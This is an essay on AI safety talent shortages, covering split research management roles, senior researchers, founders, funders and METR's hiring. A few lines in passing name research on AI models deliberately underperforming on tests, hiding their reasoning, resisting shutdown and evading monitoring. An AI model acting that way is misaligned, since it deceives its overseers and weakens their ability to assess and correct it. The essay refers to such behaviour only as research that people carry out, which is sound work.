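Anthropic later said on its *Research Manager, Interpretability* page, where people can register interest, that the team had no open Research Manager positions, and it invited research engineers and scientists to apply instead. A copy of the page listed in July 2026 had the same notice. The vacancy could have closed because the team hired managers, promoted researchers or reorganized. The advertised salaries do little to explain the change. The range went from $320,000–$485,000 in 2024 to $340,000–$425,000, so its midpoint fell slightly, but neither range includes equity.

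### Splitting the job in two

An employer who can't find people to do both technical supervision and line management can give the two jobs to different people. According to the MATS contributor, Google DeepMind did this by separating People Managers from Research Leads, and several growing technical organizations had also made their management posts less demanding. When the jobs are split, a "research lead" leaves people management to a colleague, whereas the 80,000 Hours career review included managing a team in its definition.

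The contributor predicted that Anthropic would also restructure if a lack of managers became a serious obstacle. Anthropic was already splitting the role. It explained in its 2024 advertisement that leading a larger team in research, engineering, project management and people management was too much for one person to sustain, so it preferred to pair a technical lead with a team manager. Anthropic's *Team Manager, Alignment Finetuning* describes the same pairing for a team that works on models' values, honesty and character.

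Splitting line management from technical supervision can reduce the number of people who need research taste, even if it doesn't save labor. Suppose each researcher needs two hours of line management and two hours of technical supervision a week, and each person who provides either has 20 hours a week for it. A person who does both can look after five researchers, so 50 researchers need ten such people. If the jobs are separate, each specialist can look after ten researchers, so 50 researchers need five technical supervisors and five people managers. The total is still ten, but only the five technical supervisors need research taste.

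Separating research supervision from line management makes a large difference when research taste is scarce. Four people with taste can supervise 20 researchers if they also do the line management, or 40 if four people managers work alongside them. A few of the employers MATS interviewed in 2024 had another reason to separate the jobs, because they found that strong research vision seldom came with a willingness to compromise.

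Coordination uses up some of the gain. If each pair spends four hours a week agreeing on priorities and comparing notes, each person has 16 hours left and can supervise eight researchers, so four pairs can supervise 32. Researchers may also get conflicting instructions from their two managers. A lab of eight people would gain little from the split, because it would need two managers for a group that one might handle.

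### How much research ability a manager needs

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that a great research manager need not be a great researcher, and that some people planning research careers could achieve more by managing. Nanda's experience partly supports this. He told Wiblin that managing is "a very different skill from being a good researcher", and that the most famous PhD supervisors are often the worst because they are too busy or lack the patience. He thinks many researchers supervise only grudgingly, but he enjoys it and thinks he can have much more impact by making 10 to 20 other people better. *Advice for budding research managers coaches after 6 months* similarly says that a manager must want to help people but can learn about AI safety.

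These are good reasons not to promote people for their papers alone, but they don't show that a manager doesn't need technical judgment. Nanda had published influential research, and a brilliant researcher may supervise badly because they lack time.

Kidd thinks the field should recruit many more Amplifiers, but he still expects them to be technical. He compared them to the technical program managers who coordinate engineers at software companies, and said that one who couldn't code would struggle. He also thought technical skills were harder to learn on the job than operations skills. Most research managers at MATS have some academic experience, and many have worked as AI safety researchers or data scientists. Some have come from consulting and startups.

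Anthropic asked for much more in its September 2026 advertisement for a *Research Manager, Biological Safety*. In this combined role, one person manages the team and sets its technical direction. The team builds tests of what AI models can do in biology, and classifiers that help stop people from misusing the models. Its manager decides when a safeguard is ready to ship, and needs enough technical depth to review a test's design and question why a classifier failed. A manager who took the team's results on trust might release a safeguard that didn't work.

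Anthropic has also started asking for more technical knowledge from managers who work alongside a research lead. In 2024, applicants to manage interpretability researchers needed either experience with the team's research or the motivation to learn about it. On the later page, Anthropic looks for a background in machine learning or a related field and a record of leading highly technical teams. Managers without that background may have struggled, or the company may have had enough applicants to be choosier.

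Even line management takes some technical understanding. Two researchers may finish a year with nothing to publish, one because a sensible experiment gave a negative result and the other because of careless work. A manager who can't tell the difference will have trouble setting their pay fairly. The manager can ask the research lead, but frequent questions would use up the time that splitting the job was supposed to free.

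*Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* proposes that researchers take short contracts as research managers and then return to research, or stay if the work suits them. This would add managers with technical judgment and let researchers test whether they like managing without giving up their research careers. But fellows and staff would have to get used to a new manager each time a contract ended.

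Senior staff at AI safety organizations disagree about whether outsiders could do the job instead. One argued in an interview that even a strong project manager would struggle without a background close to research, while another thought a newcomer could learn the context in weeks and that seniority mattered more. They may have had different jobs in mind. A few weeks could be enough for an experienced manager to take over recruiting and performance reviews on a team with a good research lead, but would not be enough to learn which of a junior researcher's failed experiments is worth repeating.

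## Senior individual contributors: people who need little supervision

An employer who can't find enough managers can instead look for researchers who need little supervision. These senior individual contributors may be no smarter than their junior colleagues, and the difference between the two groups often shows only when something goes wrong.

Suppose a researcher builds a detector for lies told by a language model, and it catches 95% of the lies in a test set. A junior researcher might spend the next month writing up the result. A more experienced one might notice that the lies in the test set are longer than the true statements, repeat the test with statements of equal length, and find that the score falls to 60%. They then have to decide which follow-up experiment would show whether the detector can be fixed, and when to give up on it. A senior individual contributor usually gets these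 decisions right without anyone checking, and finishes with a result that other people can rely on.

All these decisions fall within one project. Someone else, the agenda-setter, may have decided that detecting lies was worth the effort and persuaded six other people to work on it too. Both roles need research taste, but an agenda-setter with bad judgment can waste years of a whole team's work, while a senior individual contributor mostly wastes months of their own.

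In MATS's 2024 interviews, the AI companies' safety teams that wanted experienced Iterators looked for a strong machine learning background. Their backlog included many questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments, so they needed people who could design a series of experiments as well as run one. They also set a high bar for software skills, because many developers would struggle in their large codebases. Small organizations wanted Iterators too but would accept less experience, so only the companies' demand was clearly for senior individual contributors.

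### When employers ask for senior people because they lack managers

By late 2025, the preference for experienced people had spread well beyond AI companies because, as MATS Research found, many organizations lacked supervisors. Some of the demand for experienced people would disappear if these organizations had more managers.

Suppose a lab wants to complete three more projects a year. A senior researcher can finish one alone, and a junior with a good supervisor can finish half of one. The lab could hire three senior researchers, or one supervisor and six juniors. If seniors and supervisors cost $400,000 a year and juniors cost $150,000, the three seniors would cost $1.2 million and the supervised team $1.3 million. The lab could truthfully report a shortage of either three senior researchers or one supervisor. A funder who added up such reports would get very different totals depending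 on how each lab described its problem.

This substitution works best when the research divides into many similar pieces, as a backlog of experiments often does, and the lab can wait while the juniors learn. It works badly for finding a subtle fault in a large training system, which one engineer with years of experience might do in a week and six well-supervised juniors might never do. A lab with a strict headcount limit would also prefer the three seniors, because the supervised team takes up seven posts.

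Senior researchers can't always replace a supervisor. If a lab already has juniors whose work nobody checks, hiring more senior people to work on their own projects won't help those juniors. Some senior researchers would supervise if asked, but they would have less time for their own research.

### Hiring on a colleague's word

An employer with no time to supervise a new hire has to know in advance that the person won't need supervision. MATS Research found that employers trusted experience of working with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a colleague whose judgment they knew, far more than credentials, interviews or even publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

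An example with invented numbers shows why employers might rely on endorsements from trusted colleagues. Suppose ten of 100 applicants can work unsupervised. If interviews pass eight of those ten and 18 of the other 90, only 31% of those who pass can do the job. If trusted colleagues had worked with all 100 and endorsed the same eight but only two of the others, 80% of the endorsed applicants could do it. An employer with a spare supervisor could accept the less accurate interviews, because a new hire who turned out to need help would get it.

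An employer's trusted colleagues will have worked with only a few of the applicants. If ten applicants could do the job but the colleagues know only three of them, the employer may conclude that only three qualified people applied. This presumably hurts experienced engineers from other industries most, since few people in AI safety know their former managers.

Fellowships partly solve this problem by letting established researchers watch newcomers at work. But employers told MATS Research that three months was often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who did well only under close supervision. Some still wanted four-week work trials, which could screen four or five times as many candidates. A month might show whether someone fits a particular team, but it is unlikely to show whether they can work independently when three months often doesn't.

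### Research and production work at AI companies

AI companies need two kinds of senior people for safety work. According to MATS Research, research staff explore and test new ideas, while production staff build the successful ones into the companies' models. A change that stops a model from giving dangerous answers is not much use if it also makes the model worse at coding or following instructions. Production work therefore calls for senior software engineering skills, which typically take years in industry to develop, and nobody can study this work properly outside these companies.

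The companies fill production roles largely with their own engineers, who already know the systems. People from external fellowships have a better chance in research, especially with specific expertise, such as in evaluating language models. When a product engineer moves to a safety team, the field gains a senior individual contributor without outside recruitment, but the product team is left with a vacancy.

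The roles Rohin Shah found hardest to fill at Google DeepMind were production roles like these, so someone who heard that his team was short of senior people might wrongly think it was short of research leadership.

Research and engineering can also overlap. Anthropic tells candidates on its recruitment page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, that "engineers here do lots of research, and researchers do lots of engineering". It adds that all its papers have engineers among their authors, often as first author.

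### Do AI tools favor senior staff?

Interviewees told MATS Research that senior engineers were far more effective with AI coding tools than juniors. In their experience, senior engineers noticed and corrected poor design in AI-generated code, while juniors often accepted it and produced tangled code that somebody later had to rewrite. Organizations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years.

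Early experiments mostly suggested the opposite. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reviews a trial of 4,867 developers in which AI assistants raised productivity by an average of 26%, with the gains concentrated among juniors. In another trial, AI tools slowed experienced open-source maintainers by 19% on their own projects. But these trials paired each developer with one assistant, and many engineers now direct several agents at once.

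Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes observational research covering the period up to the end of 2024, which already found that only experienced programmers became more productive with AI. They used it for 27% of their code, compared with 37% for less experienced programmers. Corvinus University, reporting the same research, gives the experienced group's gain as 6.2%, but that figure counts code contributions and doesn't measure the code's quality.

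Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) only partly supports the MATS finding. It analyzed about 400,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, using Claude to rate each user's expertise at the task. Novices achieved a verified success, with evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate to expert. Most of the benefit therefore came with basic competence. The ratings also measured knowledge of the particular task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner. These results are a good reason to avoid hiring people who don't understand the work, but a weaker reason to require ten years of experience.

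Evidence from companies is also mixed. IT Brew's *When senior coders ‘vibe’ more than their junior peers* (2026) reports one firm's estimate, based on its engineers' own reports, that AI saved senior engineers about 30% of their time and juniors 12% to 15%. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that senior engineers at Microsoft were somewhat more likely than mid-level ones to try a new coding agent, but found no clear difference in whether the two groups kept using it.

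Some employers are already hiring as if experience matters more. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) found that the company's hiring managers increasingly emphasized autonomy and judgment over technical domain expertise. Juniors fell from 27% of technical hires to 9% in a little over a year, according to passages of the full report quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). Unless total technical hiring at least tripled in that time, Anthropic was hiring fewer juniors than before. Yet only about a third of its machine learning managers, and a fifth of its software managers, said in April 2026 that they were hiring less because of AI.

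The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* quotes Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, explaining the change in Anthropic's hiring by saying that "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". Experienced researchers once needed large teams to run their experiments, and Claude now does much of that work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) reports that outside researchers have questioned the motives and framing of the Anthropic report. Anthropic sells AI agents, so it has a reason to credit them with changes in its hiring. Its figures also cover technical staff in general, so its safety teams may have hired differently.

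The pattern extends beyond Anthropic. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses American payroll records through September 2025 and finds a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of experienced workers held steady. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) describes interviews at 58 of Anthropic's business customers, two-thirds of which said they were hiring less because of AI. Neely cautions that a vendor's interviews with its own customers are not a census.

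None of this shows that AI safety will need more senior individual contributors. Suppose an employer has two senior researchers who each run six experiments a month and eight juniors who each run three, for a total of 36. To run the same number without juniors, it would need three seniors, one more than before, if AI agents let each senior run 12, but only one if agents let each run 36. A large backlog of experiments would keep demand for seniors up in either case, as long as someone can check the results.

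Checking AI agents' work may become the main limit. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found across 718 firms that agents raised coding productivity but that code review became a bottleneck, with longer reviews and more requests for changes. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) reports that a person in engineering or research at Anthropic would need 424 hours to read what their agents produce in a week. Such employers have good reason to want people who can quickly tell which results deserve attention.

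Hochstein also worries that an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of seniors. Even juniors who are hired may get weaker training because of AI. Some Anthropic employees say that people now ask Claude the questions they used to ask colleagues, and that they have fewer opportunities for mentorship as a result. This could free up supervisors' time, but a junior who asks only Claude may never learn which of its answers an experienced colleague would have doubted.

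### How far higher pay could help

AI safety organizations compete most directly with AI companies for senior individual contributors, because the same person could often do either job. For the same reason, more money is more likely to ease a shortage of these people than a shortage of agenda-setters. Many capable engineers and researchers already work elsewhere, and MATS estimated in 2024 that retraining an Iterator from the general workforce could take six months or more. About half of Anthropic's technical staff had no previous experience in machine learning, according to its recruitment page.

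The difference in pay can be enormous. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* gives rough annual figures of $50,000 for postdoctoral researchers, $1 million for researchers at leading AI companies and more than $30 million for a few stars. These figures are weak evidence about AI safety in 2026, because they cover AI researchers generally and combine official statistics on postdocs with a pay-comparison website's figures for OpenAI researchers and news reports about the stars. They don't show what an experienced safety researcher earns at a nonprofit, or how many people have turned down a nonprofit's offer because of the salary.

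The hiring trends don't fill that gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had adjusted mainly by changing how many people they employed, and much less by changing pay, although one would expect experienced people's pay to rise if employers increasingly wanted them. The data covers the wider economy and ends in September 2025, so pay for senior AI researchers may have moved quite differently since.

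Even a nonprofit with money to spare may hesitate to match a company's offer. Suppose it pays six senior researchers $250,000 each and finds a seventh who wants $400,000. If it has to pay all seven that much, the hire would cost an extra $1.3 million a year, made up of $400,000 in salary and $900,000 in raises for the others. The nonprofit may reasonably leave the post empty and complain of a shortage. The raises might still be worth paying if they keep some of the other six from leaving.

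How much higher pay helps the field depends on where the new people come from. A nonprofit that hires a product engineer adds someone to AI safety, but one that hires from an AI company's safety team leaves a vacancy there. Engineers who work on production safety are harder to recruit with higher pay, because a nonprofit can't offer them the chance to change the models an AI company releases at any salary.

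## Founders: people who start and run organizations

A researcher who can't find the right job at an AI company or a nonprofit can start a new organization. Founders take on work and risks that the other three roles don't involve.

### What founders do

Suppose two researchers want to set up a nonprofit that tests whether AI models resist being shut down. They need money to live on while they find out whether the idea is any good. They have to register a legal entity or find a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives grants on their behalf. They need a board with the power to dismiss them, and a first engineer willing to leave a secure job for an organization that may not exist next year. If their second grant application fails, they have to lay off the engineer and look for jobs themselves, whereas a team manager's employer usually survives a failed project.

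Founders also get little feedback. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, probably provides well over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. It warns prospective founders in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that a nonprofit has no rising revenue to show that its plan is working, and that even a company's revenue won't necessarily track its effect on safety. A founder could spend years trying to prevent a catastrophe without learning whether the work made it less likely.

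Someone hired to lead an existing organization inherits its staff, funders and reputation. BERI, a nonprofit that supports research collaborations, advertised for a deputy director who would eventually take over. The role covered finance, compliance, legal coordination and staffing, work that would make up five or six jobs at a larger organization. BERI's next leader may do as much administration as a founder, but won't have to persuade anyone that BERI should exist.

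Some jobs are only partly founder roles. Idealist's *Executive Director, New Grassroots AI Org* advertised for a "founding leader" to build a campaign group that already had funding and a set of demands. The new director would recruit a team, as founders do, but other people had already taken the initial risk of starting the group.

### The case that AI safety undervalues founders

In November 2025, Ryan Kidd of MATS argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field gives too little status to founders and people who build training programs, and too much to researchers and prolific writers. He thought this drove potential founders away and slowed the field's growth. He admitted that his post contained many "hot takes" with less evidence than he would like, and that as a founder he had a conflict of interest. Kidd also advises Halcyon Futures, an incubator he praised in the comments,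 and joined the board of another, Catalyze Impact, in 2026.

Kidd noted that applications to MATS were rising quickly, but deployed research talent was growing by only 25% a year, or about sixfold over eight years. He wanted the field to grow between tenfold and a hundredfold in that time, which would take annual growth of 33% to 78%. He concluded that training programs and founders were the main constraints, because one good founder can create jobs for many researchers. The figures show that growth would have to speed up to meet his target, but a lack of mentors or money could have produced the same figures.

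Kidd offered several explanations for the lack of founders. People who worry about AI catastrophes tend to be skeptical and averse to risk, which suits them poorly to raising venture capital and launching products. Researchers often get higher pay, more status and better access to offices and advisers than founders do. The movements that popularized AI safety admired the lone genius with a technical insight more than the person who could organize a hundred others. Grantmakers had sometimes deliberately held back the growth of young organizations, which made founders less confident that anyone would support an ambitious plan.

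Most of his remedies aimed to raise founders' status or make it easier to start an organization. He wanted podcasts to interview more founders, career advisers to treat founding as seriously as other careers, and funders to invite proposals for new organizations and give examples of what they wanted. He also suggested that shared offices host events for aspiring founders, and that training programs introduce them to mentors, funders and fiscal sponsors.

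### Objections to encouraging more founders

One commenter, who Kidd said had long experience selecting grantees, agreed that many more people should found organizations but called Kidd's arguments weak. The commenter argued that if the aim was just to employ more people in AI safety, they could join large organizations such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which can absorb a lot of talent. Kidd doubted that a great founder would do more to grow the field by joining a large organization than by starting a research organization or training program.

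They also had different founders in mind. The commenter mainly meant the founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind, which build the systems that AI safety researchers worry about. Kidd mainly meant the founders of organizations such as Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research, which study those systems' risks. Someone who thinks first of OpenAI will be less keen to encourage founders in general.

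The commenter expected that young people urged to start something "in AI safety" would mostly sell training environments to AI companies, which would probably make things worse. Kidd knew of only two such startups from AI safety, compared with about 150 organizations that promoted AI safety. The commenter replied that the business had only recently become highly profitable, and offered to bet that many more such startups would appear within one to two years.

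Kidd and the commenter also disagreed about selection. Kidd thought the field could attract many more people and keep its standards by rejecting the weak ones. The commenter answered that some rejected applicants stay and learn to imitate the signs of quality that selectors look for, and some press for lower standards, so every signal becomes less informative. Kidd pointed out that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and that technical measures such as coding scores had improved. This did not persuade the commenter, who thought that more applicants competing to look good would make selection harder.

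A lower acceptance rate shows that applications grew faster than places, which fits either view. The coding scores are better evidence that participants' technical skill improved, but the commenter cared more about whether they understood the risks and had good strategic judgment. Selecting founders is probably harder still, because no coding test measures whether someone can choose a worthwhile project and keep a team together for three years.

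The commenter's most important objection was that founders need strategic judgment of their own, because no market will correct them. A bad safety nonprofit can survive as long as a funder likes it, whereas a bad software company runs out of customers. The commenter therefore favored founders who had shown their judgment by publishing their thinking, or had trained for a substantial period under someone who had done so. Kidd agreed that founders should test their ideas thoroughly, but didn't think they had to do it through original research or forum posts. The exception was founders of research organizations, who Kidd thought should often lead papers.

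The commenter was asking for someone who can both set an agenda and run an organization. Kidd's list of successful founders includes many in research-heavy roles. He took this as a sign that the field rewards technical prestige, but it could also mean that research judgment helps founders succeed.

### Too few founders or too little support

In spring 2026, the review *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no solid evidence that AI safety had too few founders, only posts that relied on anecdotes or on reasoning from vague information. Its guess was that people start at most a few dozen organizations each year, that fewer survive, and that perhaps only a handful have much impact. It found no incubator that had published information about a scarcity of promising founders. Its tentative view was still that the field could use more founders, but it suggested that there might be enough potential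 founders and not nearly enough support for them.

Incubators had in fact complained of a founder shortage. In a job advertisement, Catalyze Impact (2025) said the key bottleneck was a lack of talented founders building the necessary organizations. BlueDot, whose *Incubator Week* lets pairs of potential founders work together for five days, also says that AI safety needs more founders. But neither organization says how many good applicants it looked for and failed to find, so the review was right about the lack of data.

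Catalyze Impact's pilot attracted more than 200 applicants and incubated 11 organizations. If each had two founders, the program took about one applicant in nine. The rest might have been unpromising, or the program might have had no room for them. Catalyze Impact's original proposal, *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator*, fits the review's alternative better than the later advertisement does. The staff had spoken to promising people who wanted to start organizations or already had, and designed the program around the obstacles they described.

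The number of founders also depends on how financially risky it is to try. EA Funds, a grantmaker, points out that founding usually means months of uncertain fundraising when a safe job is available, and that a first grant of $25,000 can determine whether a pilot happens. Suppose 100 people could each run a useful organization. Ten might try if they had to go six months without pay, while thirty might try if they could get a small grant within weeks. Funders would then see three times as many founders with no change in anyone's ability.

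Support has grown quickly since the review appeared. BlueDot offers grants of up to $200,000 within two weeks of a successful pitch, and its first 50 participants have raised more than $10 million from other funders. Kairos, which supports university groups, has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving, partly to incubate organizations. MATS opened a track for founders in autumn 2026 and claimed on its *Founding and Field-Building* page that there were more promising ideas than "general managers" to champion them.

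The research center Constellation believes people still exploring ideas already have plenty of support. It thinks the difficult stage comes next, when founders have a plan and perhaps some money but lack staff, relationships and candid advice. Its new residency offers six months of help at this stage, but only to three to six teams at a time. A founder might therefore get a first grant easily but struggle to get much further.

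If lack of support was the main obstacle, this new help should produce noticeably more good organizations over the next year or two. If it produces many applications but few good organizations, that will be evidence that able founders are rare.

### Headhunting founders

By late 2025, Coefficient Giving was choosing projects it wanted and recruiting people to found them. It has since added a public call for founders, *Project Tailwind*, supported by talent scouts, direct outreach and a bounty for successful referrals. Grants start at $200,000 and can exceed $200 million. Founders may propose their own ideas and can pay themselves and their staff competitive salaries.

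In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grantmaking says that many people, especially staff at leading AI companies, could have more impact by starting their own projects. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Even if the number of capable founders doubled in those two years, about three times as much money would be available for each. This is a good reason to think another capable founder would be valuable, which is the marginal-value sense of a shortage.

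Funders can also spend the money on expanding existing organizations. Coefficient Giving has committed more than $70 million over two years to help Redwood Research expand, and is paying for Epoch AI to roughly triple its capacity. This kind of growth requires more team managers but no founders.

A lack of grantmakers can also look like a lack of founders. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* argues that most of the tens of billions of dollars philanthropists hope to spend over the next several years is delayed because only a tiny number of advisers can vet projects and headhunt founders. Coefficient Giving similarly names staff time as the main limit on its impact, and doesn't expect to answer every submission to Project Tailwind. If nobody has time to read a good founder's proposal, the founder may give up, and the project will still seem to lack a founder.

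### Why job advertisements can't show the gap

Counting vacancies can miss a shortage of founders, because an organization that does not exist cannot advertise for one. Suppose a field needs twenty organizations and has fifteen, all fully staffed. A count of vacancies would show no shortage, even if nobody were working on five important problems. The closest substitute is a list of projects that a funder wants, but the length of that list depends on the funder's ambitions and view of what matters.

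A shortage of hired leaders should be easier to see than a shortage of founders, because existing organizations can advertise the job. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites anecdotal reports of a few organizations that had struggled for a long time to find a leader, and suggests that the field probably lacks leaders because it lacks senior people generally. It also cites a 2024 survey in which leadership and strategy skills ranked as the most valuable to recruit for, though the survey covered effective altruism, the movement from which much of AI safety grew, and its results may not apply to AI safety itself.

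Even these vacancies can disappear without anyone suitable filling them. If a director leaves and a year-long search for a replacement fails, a researcher may take the job out of duty. The advertisement comes down, and outsiders don't see that the organization has lost a researcher or that its new director would rather be doing experiments. Counting researchers who became directors wouldn't measure the shortage either, because some reluctant leaders turn out to be good at the job.

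### How research careers filter founders

According to the review, incubators and funders usually want founders to have credibility, and people in AI safety usually earn it through research. Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants and select mainly for research skills, so someone who would be excellent at building an organization may never get far enough to ask for funding.

Suppose among 1,000 people who want to work on AI safety, 100 could run an organization well and 50 could win a research fellowship. If the two abilities are unrelated, only about five people have both, so requiring a fellowship first would exclude about 95 of the 100 capable leaders. The loss would be smaller if the abilities tend to go together. Some of the 95 would also have been poor founders of research organizations because they couldn't tell good research from bad, but founders of organizations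 that recruit staff or run public campaigns need that judgment much less.

Research programs do produce founders. MATS reports that 10% of the alumni who graduated before 2025 co-founded AI safety startups that are still active, and MATS (2026) counts more than 30 initiatives founded by its alumni. These figures are impressive for a program designed to train researchers. But the 10% excludes founders whose startups closed, and several alumni may have founded the same startup, so it is neither a success rate nor a count of organizations. It also doesn't measure how many better founders the program rejected because their research was weak.

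The new MATS track admits founders without a traditional research background, and one of its mentors will consider people who helped scale a startup or rose quickly at a leading consultancy. The largest grants still go to people with outstanding research records. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute led by Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after their first conversation. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving, who worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute.

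Co-founders could ease the problem by dividing the work. In the example above, only five people have both research ability and leadership ability, but the 50 people with research ability could in principle pair up with 50 of the 100 capable leaders. Catalyze Impact and BlueDot help people find co-founders, though a pair also has to agree on a plan and trust each other for years.

### Founding or leading instead of joining an AI company

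In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Irving argued that many safety researchers at AI companies should leave for governments or nonprofits because of diminishing returns. The companies already employ many safety researchers, so one more adds less there than at an institution with few. He accepted that it would probably be bad if they all left for government.

Suppose the value of an employer's safety research grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers, so that a person joining n others adds roughly 1/n. Someone joining 200 colleagues at a company would add 1/200, and someone joining 20 at a government institute would add 1/20, ten times as much. The advantage disappears if safety research at the company is ten times as valuable overall, perhaps because its researchers can change the models that people actually use. Irving thought researchers overrate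 how much their own projects depend on them, since colleagues would probably pick up some of the work. He also valued government because it is close to policy and national security, and because some governments listen only to other governments.

Kidd reached a similar conclusion about founders, reasoning that the field needs to grow, while Irving's argument covers ordinary research jobs as well as leadership. Both have a stake in the answer, since Kidd trains people for such jobs and Irving's organization, Resolution, was hiring when the interview appeared.

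A senior researcher who leaves an AI company for one of these posts does not necessarily become a founder. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving invited experienced research directors to take over his job at the UK institute, where they would have an existing staff and a government budget. Irving himself became a founder when he left, and the institute had to fill his senior post.

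## One employer's shortage claim read against its job advertisements

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests how dangerous advanced AI models are, sometimes before their developers release them. In August 2026, Business Insider reported that Beth Barnes, METR's founder and head, said it could raise the money it needed but that a lack of people limited its growth. METR publishes pay ranges and detailed job descriptions, so outsiders can compare her claim with the jobs it was trying to fill.

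### People or money

According to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, METR had 35 staff and Barnes wanted a team many times larger. METR couldn't find enough people even though it offered up to $503,000 a year. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage limited how many questions the team could study, particularly about how models reason internally. Parikh would have liked the whole field to have ten times as many people. Neither Barnes nor Parikh specified whether METR lacked agenda-setters, team managers or senior individual contributors, and more work on models' reasoning could require any of the three.

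Barnes had earlier written, in an appeal for donations on *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, that METR's recruiting was "to some degree, constrained by our fundraising", especially because AI companies were raising pay so fast. The appeal probably dates from 2025, because a reply congratulates METR on winning an Audacious Project grant "last year", and Longterm Wiki dates that $17 million grant to October 2024.

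The two statements conflict less than they seem to. Even in the appeal, Barnes called hiring excellent researchers and engineers the central constraint, and money mattered because it would help pay for them. If METR raised enough over the following year, both statements could have been true when she made them. A change in METR's donation rules fits this explanation. At the time of the appeal, it would accept donations from individual AI company employees, within limits, but by November 2026 it refused them. An organization that badly needed money would have found it harder to refuse, although METR may have put its independence first.

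In an older comment, Barnes named a third constraint. METR was then somewhat short of capacity, but she thought AI companies' willingness to share access and information was a bigger obstacle. Hiring more evaluators doesn't help much if developers won't let them see the models. By late August 2026, according to METR's advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*, METR had started placing researchers inside AI companies for up to several weeks at a time to investigate incidents and test the companies' monitoring. Better access creates more work, so METR could have become short of people even if the number of qualified people was growing.

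Money could also still be an obstacle because METR can't offer equity. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Business Insider that METR's pay was close to that of AI companies but came without equity. Suppose a company offers a researcher a salary of $450,000 and shares worth $600,000 a year, and METR offers $500,000. METR's salary is higher, but its total offer is worth less than half as much. METR could truthfully report that it had the money for the post and couldn't find anyone to take it. That would be a shortage in the vacancy sense, but it would be little evidence of how many people could do the job.

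### A post that combined three roles

Since at least May 2024, METR has advertised for people who can do several jobs at once. Around that time, it wanted someone to recruit and lead a team that would build tests of whether models are dangerous. Candidates needed leadership ability, engineering talent and good research direction, so one person would have to be a team manager, a senior individual contributor and, to some extent, an agenda-setter. METR suggested that the post might suit former founders, engineering managers or "research leads with software engineering experience", but didn't explain what such a research lead would have done. Someone who had run one project well and someone who had set the direction for ten people could both have thought the phrase described them.

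By December 2025, METR was looking for someone to take charge of a whole area of research, such as whether models deliberately do badly on tests or how much they can think without revealing it in their written reasoning. It used the same description under two titles, *Research Workstream Lead* and *Research Stream Lead*. The table below matches the main requirements to the roles they fit best.

| What METR asked the lead to do | Closest role |
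|---|---|
| Work out with other teams which questions METR has to answer to assess catastrophic risk | Agenda-setter |
| Publish foundational work that becomes the standard way to think about a problem | Agenda-setter |
| Answer research questions cheaply, knowing when to be quick and when to be careful | Senior individual contributor |
| Improve METR's risk reports and describe results without exaggeration | Senior individual contributor |
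| Recruit a strong team, maintain high standards and develop the best people | Team manager |
| Keep the team motivated and learning something meaningful every week or two | Team manager |

None of these requirements fits a founder, but some could fit more than one other role. For example, a lead might answer research questions mostly by supervising other people's experiments, which would be part of a team manager's job.

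METR set a very high standard for foundational work. It gave as an example its own research on time horizons, which measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years, and governments and AI companies now use the measure. Few researchers produce work this influential, and METR wanted someone who could do it while managing a team.

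METR accepted a much wider range of backgrounds than this suggests. Its ideal candidate had led strong teams working on advanced models, but it would also consider engineering managers, researchers with several influential publications, and research managers from fields such as quantitative trading who had kept up with the AI literature. Founding a successful startup or creating widely used open-source software could also count as evidence that someone had the skills or could learn them quickly.

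A manager from a trading firm might never have set an AI research agenda, and a researcher with excellent papers might never have managed anyone. METR presumably expected some candidates to learn the missing part of the job or get help with it. METR's *Careers* lists a budget for management coaching, which would help the researcher more than it would help a manager who lacked research taste.

If the post stayed open, outsiders could not tell from the vacancy alone which role was hard to fill. METR might have rejected twenty good managers because their research ideas were weak, which would suggest a lack of agenda-setters among the applicants. It might instead have rejected twenty good researchers because they couldn't run a team, which would suggest that the applicants lacked team managers.

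### One advertisement for engineers, scientists and leads

In March 2026, METR moved its research vacancies into a general advertisement. One version, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, still separated the roles. METR had three main research streams, on what models can do, whether people can catch them taking unwanted actions, and whether a model capable of causing a catastrophe would be likely to do so. It wanted individual contributors for the first two streams. For the third, it wanted a Research Stream Lead with management skills and planned to recruit individual contributors later.

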